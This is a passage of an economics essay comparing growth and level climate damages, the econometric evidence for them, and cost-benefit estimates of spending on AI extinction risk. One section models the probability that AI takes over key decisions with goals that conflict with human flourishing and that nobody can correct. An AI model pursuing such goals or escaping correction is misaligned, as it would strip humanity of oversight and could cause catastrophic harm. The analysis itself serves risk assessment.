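| Hambel and colleagues, moderate damage | Average output loss in 2100 | $10.63 | $11.12 | 1.05 |
| Hambel and colleagues, severe damage | Output path, approximately | $18.07 | $42.86 | 2.4 |

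Guivarch and Pottier hold the total loss equal. They use a simplified DICE in which warming can lower productivity growth either in proportion to temperature or in proportion to its square, and compare both with the standard squared damage to output. For each kind of damage they proceed as follows:

1. They run the economy with no warming, then with warming and no emission cuts.
2. They work out the total loss from the warming, as a share of consumption given up for ever.
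3. They calculate the social cost of carbon when emission cuts follow the best possible path.
4. They repeat this with weaker and stronger damage, which gives a curve of carbon cost against total loss.

They can then see which kind of damage gives the higher social cost of carbon at the same total loss. They make this comparison for nine combinations of preferences, with ρ at 1%, 1.5% or 2% and γ at 1, 2 or 3.

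Moving damages from output to growth can raise or lower the social cost of carbon. When growth damage is proportional to temperature, the direction depends on γ, and at γ = 2 the social cost of carbon rises only if ρ is low. When growth damage rises with the square of temperature, as output damage does in DICE, the social cost of carbon falls in all nine cases, though the difference almost disappears at γ = 1.

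Growth damage arrives later than output damage, so output damage has to be larger in the first decades for the total losses to match. The social cost of carbon is therefore higher for output damage when preferences give little weight to the distant future.

The figures from Hambel and colleagues fit this pattern, although the researchers matched the two kinds of damage by output in 2100 rather than by total loss. Their moderate case also compares growth damage that is proportional to temperature with output damage that rises with the square of temperature. With ordinary utility and γ = 1, growth damage gives a higher social cost of carbon than output damage, $10.80 against $9.25. At γ = 2, it gives a slightly lower one, $5.61 against $5.80.

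A higher social cost of carbon does not always mean that climate policy as a whole is worth more. Guivarch and Pottier compare cases with the same total loss and find that people gain most from the best policy when growth damage rises with the square of temperature, even though the social cost of carbon is low in that case. Emission cuts do little to temperatures in the first decades, so they are best at preventing damage that comes late.

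These results change how to read the factor of 2.7. Dietz and Stern, like Moyer and colleagues, "allocate" a share of the damage to productivity. Guivarch and Pottier show that, despite the word, this raises the total loss, which grows quickly with the share because damage to productivity carries over. Dietz and Stern and Moyer and colleagues also make damage rise with the square of temperature. With that shape, growth damage gives a lower social cost of carbon than level damage when total losses are equal, so most or all of the increase in both studies probably comes from assuming more damage. Moore and Diaz make growth damage proportional to temperature, so the growth channel itself may account for part of their factor, depending on ρ and γ.

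The extra damage may be real. Economists who estimate lost harvests or higher cooling bills measure the loss at a given temperature, so a modeller can reasonably hold that figure fixed and ask what follows if some of the loss is permanent. If warming does permanently lower productivity, the total loss is larger than standard DICE implies and the higher carbon cost is correct. Guivarch and Pottier accept this. Their own test also has a weakness, because it holds the total loss fixed and nobody can observe that loss. They recommend that modellers report the total loss alongside the carbon cost, so that readers can see how much of a change in the carbon cost comes from a change in the total loss.

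The factors of 2.7 and 6 are therefore unsafe to use as multipliers elsewhere. If an estimate of the harm from an AI catastrophe already includes all the output lost in later years, multiplying it by either factor would count much of that loss twice.

### A recent model with AI in it

Assumptions about economic growth itself can also change the social cost of carbon. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to the 2023 version of DICE, in which warming reduces output. In their model, AI speeds up productivity growth, automates tasks, uses a lot of energy, and helps people adapt to warming. They consider one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect resembles that of the Industrial Revolution and income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100.

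With little climate policy, the social cost of carbon in 2100 is $492 a tonne without AI, $376 with modest AI and $4,107 with transformative AI. Transformative AI thus raises it more than eightfold, a larger factor than Moore and Diaz obtained by moving damage to growth. The increase here comes from a richer economy that emits more and has more to lose. With the best carbon tax, the gap is much smaller, $356 without AI and $557 with transformative AI, because the tax prevents most of the extra warming.

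The same difference in policy affects comparisons between the studies of growth damage. Moyer and colleagues measure the cost of a tonne with no new climate policy, while Dietz and Stern measure it on a path where people cut emissions in response to the threat. The estimated cost of a threat to growth is much higher if the modeller assumes that nobody acts on it.

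## What temperature records say about lasting damage to growth

Moore and Diaz took their growth damage from historical estimates, so their high carbon cost is only as reliable as the evidence that hot years do lasting harm. Economists disagree widely about that evidence. If the world does little to cut emissions, their central estimates of lost output by 2100 range from about 1% to more than half.

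### Does output catch up after a hot year?

In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) compared each of 166 countries with itself from 1960 to 2010, to test whether growth was lower in years that were unusually hot for that country. This comparison stands in for an ideal experiment, in which researchers would warm one of two identical countries and compare the two.

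Most studies of this kind use some version of the following regression:

growth(t) = β₀ × T(t) + β₁ × T(t−1) + β₂ × T(t−2) + … + country term + year term + noise

T(t) is the country's average temperature in year t, and the temperatures of earlier years are called *lags*. The country term accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and the year term accounts for anything that affects all countries at once, such as a jump in the oil price.

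If heat lowers growth in the same year, β₀ is negative. If the damage is a level effect, growth rebounds the next year, so β₁ is positive and cancels β₀. Without a rebound, β₁ and the later β's are zero. The sum of all the β's is therefore the lasting effect of one hot year on output, and also the effect of a permanent degree of warming on growth in every future year.

Small errors in this sum matter because researchers project it over most of a century. If the sum is −0.1 points per degree, 3°C of permanent warming leaves output 21% lower after 80 years, whereas if it is zero, long-run growth is unharmed. Such a small difference is hard to detect, because a country's growth often changes by several points from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to the weather, and most of these records cover only about fifty years.

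A regression without lags cannot detect a rebound, so a temporary loss of output looks like lasting damage to growth. Nath and colleagues showed this with simulated data from an economy in which heat lowers output for only one year. When they left out the lags, the regression wrongly showed damage to growth.

Hot years also tend to follow one another. Newell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between one year's temperature and the next in the data that Burke and colleagues used. This makes it hard to separate the delayed effect of last year's heat from the immediate effect of this year's. Growth rates are also correlated over time, so Nath and colleagues recommend including past growth as well as past temperatures. Each extra lag removes some bias but adds another uncertain estimate to the sum.

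### The case for permanent growth effects

Burke and colleagues' main regression has no lags. It allows the effect of heat to vary with temperature, and growth is highest at an annual average of 13°C, so warming helps cold countries and harms hot ones. They apply this curve to a high-emissions scenario and assume that the effect on growth continues for as long as the heat does. Under these assumptions, world output in 2100 is 23% lower than it would be without climate change. Average income is 75% lower in the poorest 40% of countries, while the richest fifth gain slightly.

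They found nearly the same curve before and after 1990, and a similar one for rich and poor countries. They take this as a sign that neither wealth nor experience has protected economies much from heat. But the statistical uncertainty is large, and they put the chance that warming raises world output at 29%.

Burke and colleagues checked for catch-up by including up to five lags in their regressions. The estimated net effect of heat remained negative on average but became more uncertain. Newell and colleagues reran these regressions and interpreted the results differently. The lagged effects had the opposite sign to the immediate one, as they would if output were catching up, and the sum was never statistically distinguishable from zero. The central estimate is therefore no catch-up, but the margin of error is wide enough that a full recovery also fits the data.

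*Climate determinism reborn* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these regressions explain a rate of change (growth) by a level (temperature). They therefore imply that a country at 25°C will always grow more slowly than an otherwise identical country at 13°C, even if the climate never changes. The regressions still fit the past because other, unexplained factors offset the supposed effect of climate, but nothing guarantees that those factors would continue to offset it in a warmer world.

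### Eight hundred regressions on the same data

Newell and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on choices that economic theory leaves open. They combined five ways of modelling temperature, five of modelling rainfall, four versions of the level and growth effects, and eight sets of controls for other trends, which gives 800 regressions. They estimated each one on part of the historical data and checked how well it predicted the rest.

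Most of the best-performing models assumed level effects, and these imply losses of about 1–3% of world output by 2100. Some assumed growth effects, but their combined 95% range for 2100 runs from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. The preferred regression of Burke and colleagues was not among the best performers. It gives each country its own curved trend in growth, and Newell and colleagues found that such trends fit the past too closely and predict badly. Removing them changes the projection for 2100 from a loss to a gain.

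Predictive accuracy is an insensitive test for damage to growth, though. Heat explains so little of the yearly variation in growth that models without temperature predict about as well as the best models that include it. In many cases their average errors agree to four decimal places. Knowing about a permanent loss of a tenth of a point a year would hardly improve a forecast of next year's growth, but the loss would compound to a large amount by 2100. The results are therefore better evidence that damage to growth cannot be measured with these data than that there is none. Schötz (2025), in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, also found that average temperature has little predictive power. A variable related to humidity predicted best, but still weakly.

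More detailed data have not ended the disagreement. Dong, Tol and Wang studied over 1,600 regions in 196 countries from 1990 to 2015 in *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025). Using yearly data, they found that heat damages growth rather than the level of output, and that 2°C of warming would lower average income in 2100 by about 35%. They then averaged the same data over five or ten years to compare slow changes in climate with slow changes in output. The damage to growth disappeared except in extreme climates, and the projected change in world income was no longer statistically significant.

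Dong and colleagues conclude that yearly data overstate the harm, because people can adapt to a warmer climate but not to a single hot summer. That is plausible, but 26 years of data yield few ten-year averages, so their second method could easily miss a real effect.

### Countries that borrow each other's technology

Nath and colleagues looked outside the temperature record for help. Their model of countries that build on each other's technology has this equation for a country's technology Q, where Q* is the technology of the leading economies, or the *frontier*:

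Q(t) ∝ μ(t) × Q(t−1)^(1−ω) × Q*(t−1)^ω

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term μ is how efficiently the country invents and adopts technology, and heat does its damage by lowering μ. The weight ω (omega) runs from 0, for a country that develops alone, to 1, for one that relies entirely on the frontier.

Suppose permanent warming lowers μ by 0.1%. In the first year, the country's technology is 0.1% below its old path. In the second year, the gap is a new 0.1% plus a fraction 1 − ω of the first year's gap. The gap keeps growing, but as long as ω is above zero, it never exceeds 0.1% divided by ω. The table gives the gap's size for several values of ω.

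| Weight on the frontier (ω) | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Any ω above zero rules out a permanent gap in growth rates between one country and the rest. The further a country falls behind, the more it gains each year from the frontier, until that gain offsets the damage. If ω is 0.08, the lasting level loss is more than twelve times the initial damage, and most of it builds up over two or three decades.

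Three findings suggest that ω is above zero. Among rich countries, those that patent more do not have faster productivity growth. Differences between countries in productivity levels last for decades, while differences in productivity growth mostly do not. Testing one country at a time, Nath and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that a country's productivity level was average for 53–70% of countries, but could reject the same hypothesis about its growth rate for only 2–9%. Finally, they estimated ω directly, at about 0.07, from how countries' productivity has followed that of the United States.

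The second pattern is not decisive, because growth rates are so noisy that a real difference between two countries could go undetected. But large permanent effects of heat on growth would be hard to miss. Countries that are 1°C hotter have on average 8.2% lower income per person, yet between 1970 and 2019 their growth was only 0.025 percentage points a year lower, which is not statistically different from zero. Part of the income gap may have causes other than heat, such as the weaker institutions that hot countries often have.

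### Growth effects that fade

Nath and colleagues then tracked output and temperature for ten years after unexpected heat to estimate how long the damage lasts. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, such as India, an extra degree lowers output by about 1.1% in the same year. The loss reaches about 1.7% five years later, and output shows no clear recovery within the decade.

Some of the later loss comes from continuing heat, since about 35% of the extra warmth remains a year later and 20% after five years. If that heat is ignored, the loss looks like the permanent one that Burke and colleagues describe. To account for it, Nath and colleagues add up the output losses over ten years and divide them by the total extra heat over the same period. By this measure, each degree of permanent warming lowers such a country's output by about 5% in the long run, or about 3% when they replace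 the year term with controls for the world economy.

The ω that best fits these responses is 0.08 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. The first is close to the 0.07 from productivity data, which included no temperatures. But the margins of error are wide after ten years, and Nath and colleagues say that the temperature data alone cannot exclude an ω of zero. Their case against permanent damage depends on the broader history of growth.

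The next table compares three projections for 2099, when the world is 3.7°C warmer in their scenario. The figures come from the version with year terms. The first column includes only the immediate effect of heat, and the last uses the estimates of Burke and colleagues.

| Change in output by 2099 | Level effect | Growth effect that fades | Permanent growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −2.2% | −11.5% | −26.6% |
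| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4.8% | −20.6% | −86.1% |
| Asia | −4.0% | −18.0% | −73.3% |
| North America | −1.4% | −9.6% | −20.0% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.6% | +96.6% |

The disagreement is larger for individual regions than the world totals suggest. If growth effects were permanent, warming would nearly double Europe's income, and Africa would lose most of its income. Incomes have not diverged like this in the past half-century, even though countries have always differed greatly in temperature.

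Controlling for the world economy lowers the middle estimate for the world from 11.5% to 6.8%. Both figures require extrapolation, because about 35% of today's population lives in countries that would become hotter than any country in the historical data.

In a later study, *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming*, Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues (2026) use different methods and also find growth effects that eventually end. They compare temperatures in 195 countries with a climate norm that shifts as people adapt. When temperatures rise above that norm by a further 0.01°C each year, world growth per person is 0.05 percentage points lower, and losses accumulate for as long as the warming continues. Over a century, that adds up to 1°C of warming and a loss of about 5%. Unlike Burke and colleagues, they find that cold and rich countries suffer too.

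### Damage to every country at once

A country that falls behind can catch up by borrowing from the frontier, but the frontier has nobody to borrow from. In the model of Nath and colleagues its technology follows

Q*(t+1) ∝ μ*(t) × Q*(t)

which is the case of ω = 0. Permanent damage to μ*, the efficiency of innovation in the leading economies, would therefore slow growth for ever, and eventually in every country, whether the cause was heat or an AI disaster.

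Nath and colleagues roughly estimate this damage by weighting each country's loss by its patents. They find that annual frontier growth would be permanently lower by 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points. This adds 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points to the world loss in 2099, raising their two main estimates to 7.7% and 12.2%, which they report as a rounded range of 8–13%. They caution that they have no direct evidence that heat slows innovation.

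The addition also looks too small by their own equation. They multiply the fall in frontier technology by ω once, which counts only the part that reaches other countries in a single year, but countries borrow from the frontier every year. If the frontier had lost 0.09 percentage points of growth a year since 2010, a country with an ω of 0.08 would be about 7% poorer by 2099 for that reason alone.

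Comparisons between countries are poorly suited to detecting worldwide damage, because the year term removes whatever all countries have in common. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024, revised January 2026) therefore study global average temperature and measure how output changes after the world is unexpectedly warm. In data for 173 countries since 1960, unexpected warming of 1°C lowers world output per person, with the loss peaking at 14% after six years (95% range 6% to 22%). In data for 43 countries since 1860, the peak loss is 18%.

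After allowing for how long the heat lasts, they estimate that one degree of permanent warming lowers output by 22% in the first data set and 34% in the second. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, the loss is only about 3%. They attribute the difference mainly to droughts, storms and other extreme events, which depend on ocean and atmospheric conditions worldwide. Four kinds of extreme event account for about half of the effect they measure.

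If the world warms by another 2°C by 2100, Bilal and Känzig's model puts output per person 53% below its path without that warming. The model assumes that warming causes a lasting loss in the level of output rather than in its growth rate. Bilal and Känzig call this assumption conservative, so their results don't show that growth itself is safe. Burke and colleagues project a loss less than half as large for a hotter world, even though they assume permanent damage to growth. A large level effect can therefore outweigh a small growth effect for at least a century, and the size of the damage matters as much as its type.

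A level effect on this scale would also look like a growth effect while the planet is still warming. According to Bilal and Känzig, warming since 1960 has gradually slowed world growth, and by 2019 growth was a third lower than it would otherwise have been. If temperatures stopped rising, growth would eventually recover, but the lost output would not come back.

The weak point is that the data contain little independent information, because the planet has only one average temperature each year, however many countries are included. Bilal and Känzig must also assume that a tenth of a degree of warming does the same harm whether it comes from a natural fluctuation or from climate change. El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, also changes rainfall and storms around the world, so a year it warms may differ in other ways from a year that greenhouse gases make equally warm. Bilal and Känzig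 report similar results when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. Curtin re-examined their work and reports that the estimates from the data since 1960 are sensitive to El Niño. The longer series is more robust but leaves out many of the countries most exposed to climate.

Ha Minh Nguyen's International Monetary Fund working paper, *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output* (2026), reaches a similar total by another method. It uses a statistical filter to separate the slow climate trend from short-term weather, then relates that trend to long-run output in 192 countries. One degree of permanent warming is associated with about 22% lower output. It takes several decades for about half of the loss to appear, and close to a century for most of it.

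Much of this loss comes from smaller populations rather than lower output per person. Population and output per person both fall only in advanced economies, where Nguyen finds lower investment in buildings and machines but little effect on productivity. A cost-benefit analysis would have to treat this result with care, since people in a country with a smaller population aren't necessarily poorer. Two slow trends can also move together for unrelated reasons, and a filter that removes short-run weather also removes the sudden changes that make cause and effect easier to identify.

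### Whether the record can settle the question

In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, which had projected that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years regardless of emissions. Central banks had used the result in their climate scenarios. Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, blames data errors and an arbitrary choice of lags. Kotz and colleagues had estimated that a change in temperature did as much harm seven years later as in the first year, and they added up the harm from all the years. Without one anomalous observation, for Uzbekistan, the estimated damage fell sharply.

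Pielke is a critic of this whole line of research, but the episode illustrates a real dilemma in choosing how many lags to include in a regression. Leaving them out means assuming that every loss is permanent, but including many lets a single bad observation distort several of the numbers that go into the total.

Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that no method can avoid such problems. The effect of heat differs between countries, and it changes within a country as people get richer and buy air conditioning. The record contains only one observation per country per year, so if the effect could differ for every country in every year, there would be as many unknowns as observations, and no regression could estimate them. Researchers have to assume that some of this variation doesn't exist, usually by fitting one curve to the whole world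 since 1960, and a wrong assumption biases the result.

El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature and income (Pielke 2026, *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*), but Curtin and Burgess found that output rises with temperature in El Salvador and falls with it in Iraq. A regression that pools the two countries estimates an average effect that isn't accurate for either one.

They also reran three well-known studies, including those of Burke and colleagues and of Bilal and Känzig. Removing six of the more than 6,000 observations in the Burke study weakened its estimated effect by about a quarter. The influential observations are economic disasters and booms that happened to coincide with unusual weather. For example, Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year, and the Soviet Union collapsed during a cold year in Armenia. Such events then shape the regression's predictions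 of how heat will affect the United States.

Three quarters of the effect remains without those six observations, so outliers do not explain all of it. A more serious problem for projections to 2100 is that the effect depends on the period studied. It disappears in the data since 2000, according to Pielke, and there is no agreed explanation for this.

The claim that the problem is irreducible is harder to assess. Economists do not need to estimate a separate effect for every observation if the effect varies in an orderly way. For instance, Nath and colleagues let it depend on a country's usual temperature. But that is also an assumption, and El Salvador and Iraq do not fit it, because their usual temperatures are the same but the effects differ.

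Some readers took Curtin and Burgess to have shown that climate change does little economic harm. In a reply in the magazine *ProMarket*, Jabusch objects that Curtin and Burgess showed only how little we can learn from the data about the size of the harm. Curtin and Burgess write that they do not dismiss the damage from carbon emissions or the case for reducing them. In their view, very large losses are as hard to rule out as very small ones.

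Pielke goes further and doubts that a single relationship between average temperature and total output exists. Heat affects particular farms and factories, so he would rather estimate the damage sector by sector. That avoids the averaging but does not answer the question about growth, because we can measure one year's loss precisely and still not know whether the economy later makes it up.

The argument that countries do not diverge permanently holds up against most of this criticism, because it draws mainly on decades of productivity data and not on the response to individual hot years. But it does not rule out a slowdown at the frontier, which would leave every country poorer than it would otherwise have been.

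## How studies of AI risk value human extinction

The main cost-benefit studies of deadly AI catastrophes use a probability of death and a value of life where a climate model uses a damage function. Counting the deaths requires no assumption about whether a catastrophe reduces the level of output or its growth rate, so growth matters only for the value of the future that the victims would have had.

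### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income over the next decade between consumption and AI safety. At the end of the decade AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Call income y, safety spending x and consumption c = y − x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption before the danger passes, V is wellbeing over the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts V by 1% for each year of waiting. Extinction would eliminate all of V, and its probability, δ(x), falls as spending x rises.

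The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × [βV / (u′(c) × c)]

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage fall in extinction risk when spending rises by 1%. The second is the remaining risk, and the third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth $10 million. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so that life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product of the three factors is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of income.

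The full calculation depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that some of the risk is beyond anyone's control and that each additional dollar removes less of the rest.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
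| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger passes | 10 | 5–20 |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 2 | 2 |

In the baseline, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount could bring it below 0.5%. Jones also reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, because of discounting and because a 40-year-old will have lived through a quarter of their remaining years by the time the danger arrives.

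The result is that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. They should spend 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones then runs 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending on safety averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of runs, the best level is zero because the risk is so small, or safety work so ineffective, that even the first dollar spent on it does less good than a dollar of consumption.

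### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These results contain a units error, which is easiest to see in dollars. US GDP is about $85,000 per person per year, and in the baseline, spending one year's GDP reduces the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, or about $17,000 after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting. This spending costs five times its benefit, yet optimal spending in the model is about 1.6 years' worth of GDP over the decade.

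In the model, one unit of income is ten years of GDP, since a footnote treats one year's GDP as a tenth of a unit. The value of life should therefore be 18 units, but Jones enters it as 180, which is its value in single years of GDP. This makes the benefit of safety ten times too large relative to its cost.

Putting Jones's inputs into the formula with this mixture of units reproduces the 15.8%. With consistent units, and treating GDP and consumption as equal, as Jones does, the first dollar of safety spending returns only about 42 cents, so the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and in all ten variations that count only people alive today. In the recalculated simulations, the best level is zero in about 85% of runs instead of a third, and it averages roughly 0.5% of GDP instead of 8.1%.

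Jones repeated the original inputs and results in slides from August 2025. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports the 8% average and the result of zero in a third of runs. The abstract of the published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. None of these three sources mentions the problem with the units.

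The case for heavy spending is still strong if the risk is higher. With a ten-year horizon, making the risk ten times larger exactly offsets the error, so the right amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk of extinction and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

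The rough estimate of 1.8% falls to 0.18% of income, or about $55 billion a year for the United States. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, easy to justify. Spending that much every year for a decade would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. Jones's baseline assumptions imply a cut of only about 0.01 points, so the claim holds only if the risk is larger, or safety work more effective, than in the baseline.

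Jones's comparison with Covid-19 does not depend on the units. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and Jones thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. But the comparison assumes that money can reduce the risk from AI about as reliably as staying at home reduced infections. Jones also concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

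### A government case based on American deaths

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of policies against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the US government could fund the package for a decade for less than $400 billion, and that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

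They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the total is $646 billion.

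The package therefore passes even though they assume a low value of life, a high discount rate and that all costs are paid in advance. They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above five. If they also use the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio exceeds 20. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

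The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and to judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The figure is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement. In Jones's model, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is at least 20 times as effective per dollar, and this matters far more than any difference in how the two studies value a life.

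The kind of risk may explain part of that gap. Most of their money goes to protection against pandemics, including prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the itemised total. That 3% might be a far better or far worse investment than the rest, even if the ratio for the whole package is favourable.

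In this calculation, Shulman and Thornley value survivors' economic losses at zero, even though up to four ninths of humanity would survive the smallest catastrophe that fits the definition. This makes the estimate conservative. The size of those losses would depend on whether growth recovered, but the package passes the cost-benefit test without counting them.

### A risk of extinction that lasts

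Jones assumes that the danger passes after a decade. Growiec and Prettner allow extinction to come later, for instance because an AI system with good intentions causes side effects that build up unnoticed. They measure the value of the future as

∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

where C(t) is consumption in year t and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. The survival probability M(t) takes the place of a damage function. If AI kills everyone on the day it takes control, M falls to zero and the whole sum disappears.

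A constant 1% annual risk of extinction leaves humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century. If wellbeing would otherwise be steady, this risk removes half the value of the future when wellbeing is discounted at a rate ρ of 1% a year, but only a sixth when ρ is 5%. A one-time risk of extinction today removes the same share whatever ρ is, so discounting matters more for a risk that persists.

Growiec and Prettner combine four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and, if they do not at first, that nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom, which also covers permanent disempowerment, is

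p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. Their illustrative scenarios range from 0.01% to 95%. They choose these scenarios to match the published guesses of well-known experts, and they decline to pick one.

Scenarios with the same probability of doom can have very different futures at stake. In a second scenario, such AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over and a 30% chance of bad goals. The last probability is 50%, as in the first scenario, and doom is again about 20% likely. In the first scenario, however, there is a 50% chance that the AI never arrives and growth continues much as before. Growiec and Prettner expect the fastest growth, perhaps 20–30% a year, when AI takes over and serves people well. That outcome is 6% likely in the first scenario and over 10% likely in the second.

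These studies conclude that a planner who acts for humanity as a whole would pay a great deal to remove even a small probability of extinction, and might give up AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. The case for giving up AI can fail if utility has no upper bound, because enough growth can then outweigh the chance of extinction.

Their formula for utility also contains an assumption about the value of life, because it sets wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence. Extinction is therefore exactly as bad as keeping everyone at subsistence for ever. For a person who consumes ten times subsistence, a year of life is worth nine years of consumption at γ = 2 but only 2.3 at γ = 1. Changing the curvature γ therefore also changes the value of staying alive, unless the modeller adjusts the formula to hold that value fixed.

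### What growth adds to the loss

Jones holds the value of a year of life fixed. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites Jones's earlier work on AI, which values a year of life at about $250,000, or six years of consumption. We can use that figure to work out how much growth adds to the loss from extinction.

Set present consumption at 1 and use the value of one year's present consumption as the unit of wellbeing. A year of life at today's standard of living is then worth 6. With logarithmic utility, a year at consumption c is worth 6 + ln c. If consumption grows at rate g, this becomes 6 + gt after t years. Discounting at ρ and adding up all future years gives

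loss = 6/ρ + g/ρ²

The first term is the value of being alive at today's standard of living, and the second is the value of getting richer. When ρ is 1%, the first term is 600 years of consumption. The second term adds 200 years if growth is 2%, and 1,000 years if growth is 10%.

At γ = 2, a year at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. It is still worth 6 today, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an online summary of Jones's earlier work, gives the same ceiling, and one of 6.5 for the more curved case, which matches γ = 3. At γ = 2 the sum is

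loss = 7/ρ − 1/(ρ + g)

The table shows the loss in years of present consumption, with ρ at 1%.

| Growth without extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1.5% | 750 | 660 | 638 |
| 2% | 800 | 667 | 640 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 691 | 648 |

Raising growth from 2% to 10% doubles the loss from extinction under logarithmic utility but increases it by less than 4% at γ = 2. The increase is smaller at γ = 2 because people at today's standard of living already have six sevenths of the maximum wellbeing possible in a year, and they would gain most of the rest within a century or so at 2% growth.

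Ordinary disagreements about growth matter even less. If growth without extinction would have been 1.5% instead of 2%, the loss from extinction is about 6% smaller at γ = 1 and 1% smaller at γ = 2. If growth would still have been 2% but people would have been permanently a fifth poorer, the loss is about 3% smaller at γ = 1. Growth damage and level damage differ several-fold in some climate studies, but not here, because most of the loss from extinction is the loss of life itself.

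These sums run forever, so they treat humanity as a single person who never dies. For someone with 40 years left to live, growth has less time to accumulate. Raising growth from 2% to 10% increases that person's loss from 210 to 259 years of consumption at γ = 1, and from 208 to 222 at γ = 2. An analyst who counts only people alive today can therefore ignore most of the debate about explosive growth, even under logarithmic utility.

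The estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption is also uncertain. Spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years gives $250,000 a year, about 4.5 times the $56,000 of consumption that Jones uses in the later study. Using 4.5 instead of 6 lowers the loss from extinction from 800 years of consumption to 650, at γ = 1, 2% growth and a ρ of 1%. Removing three quarters of all future growth would lower the loss by the same amount.

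Longer lives could matter more than higher incomes. Jones points out that people who already live well gain little from consuming more but still want more years in which to enjoy what they consume. If AI cured cancer and heart disease, the limit on wellbeing in a single year would not limit the value of the extra years, and extinction would mean losing those years too. The limit on a single year's wellbeing also determines how much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for faster growth.

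Growth also changes what future people would pay for their own safety. At γ = 2, someone twice as rich as people today would value a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, compared with 6.7 under logarithmic utility. With high curvature, a richer society therefore spends a larger share of its income on survival, even though growth barely changes how people today value the loss from extinction.

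### Whether lives and output belong on one scale

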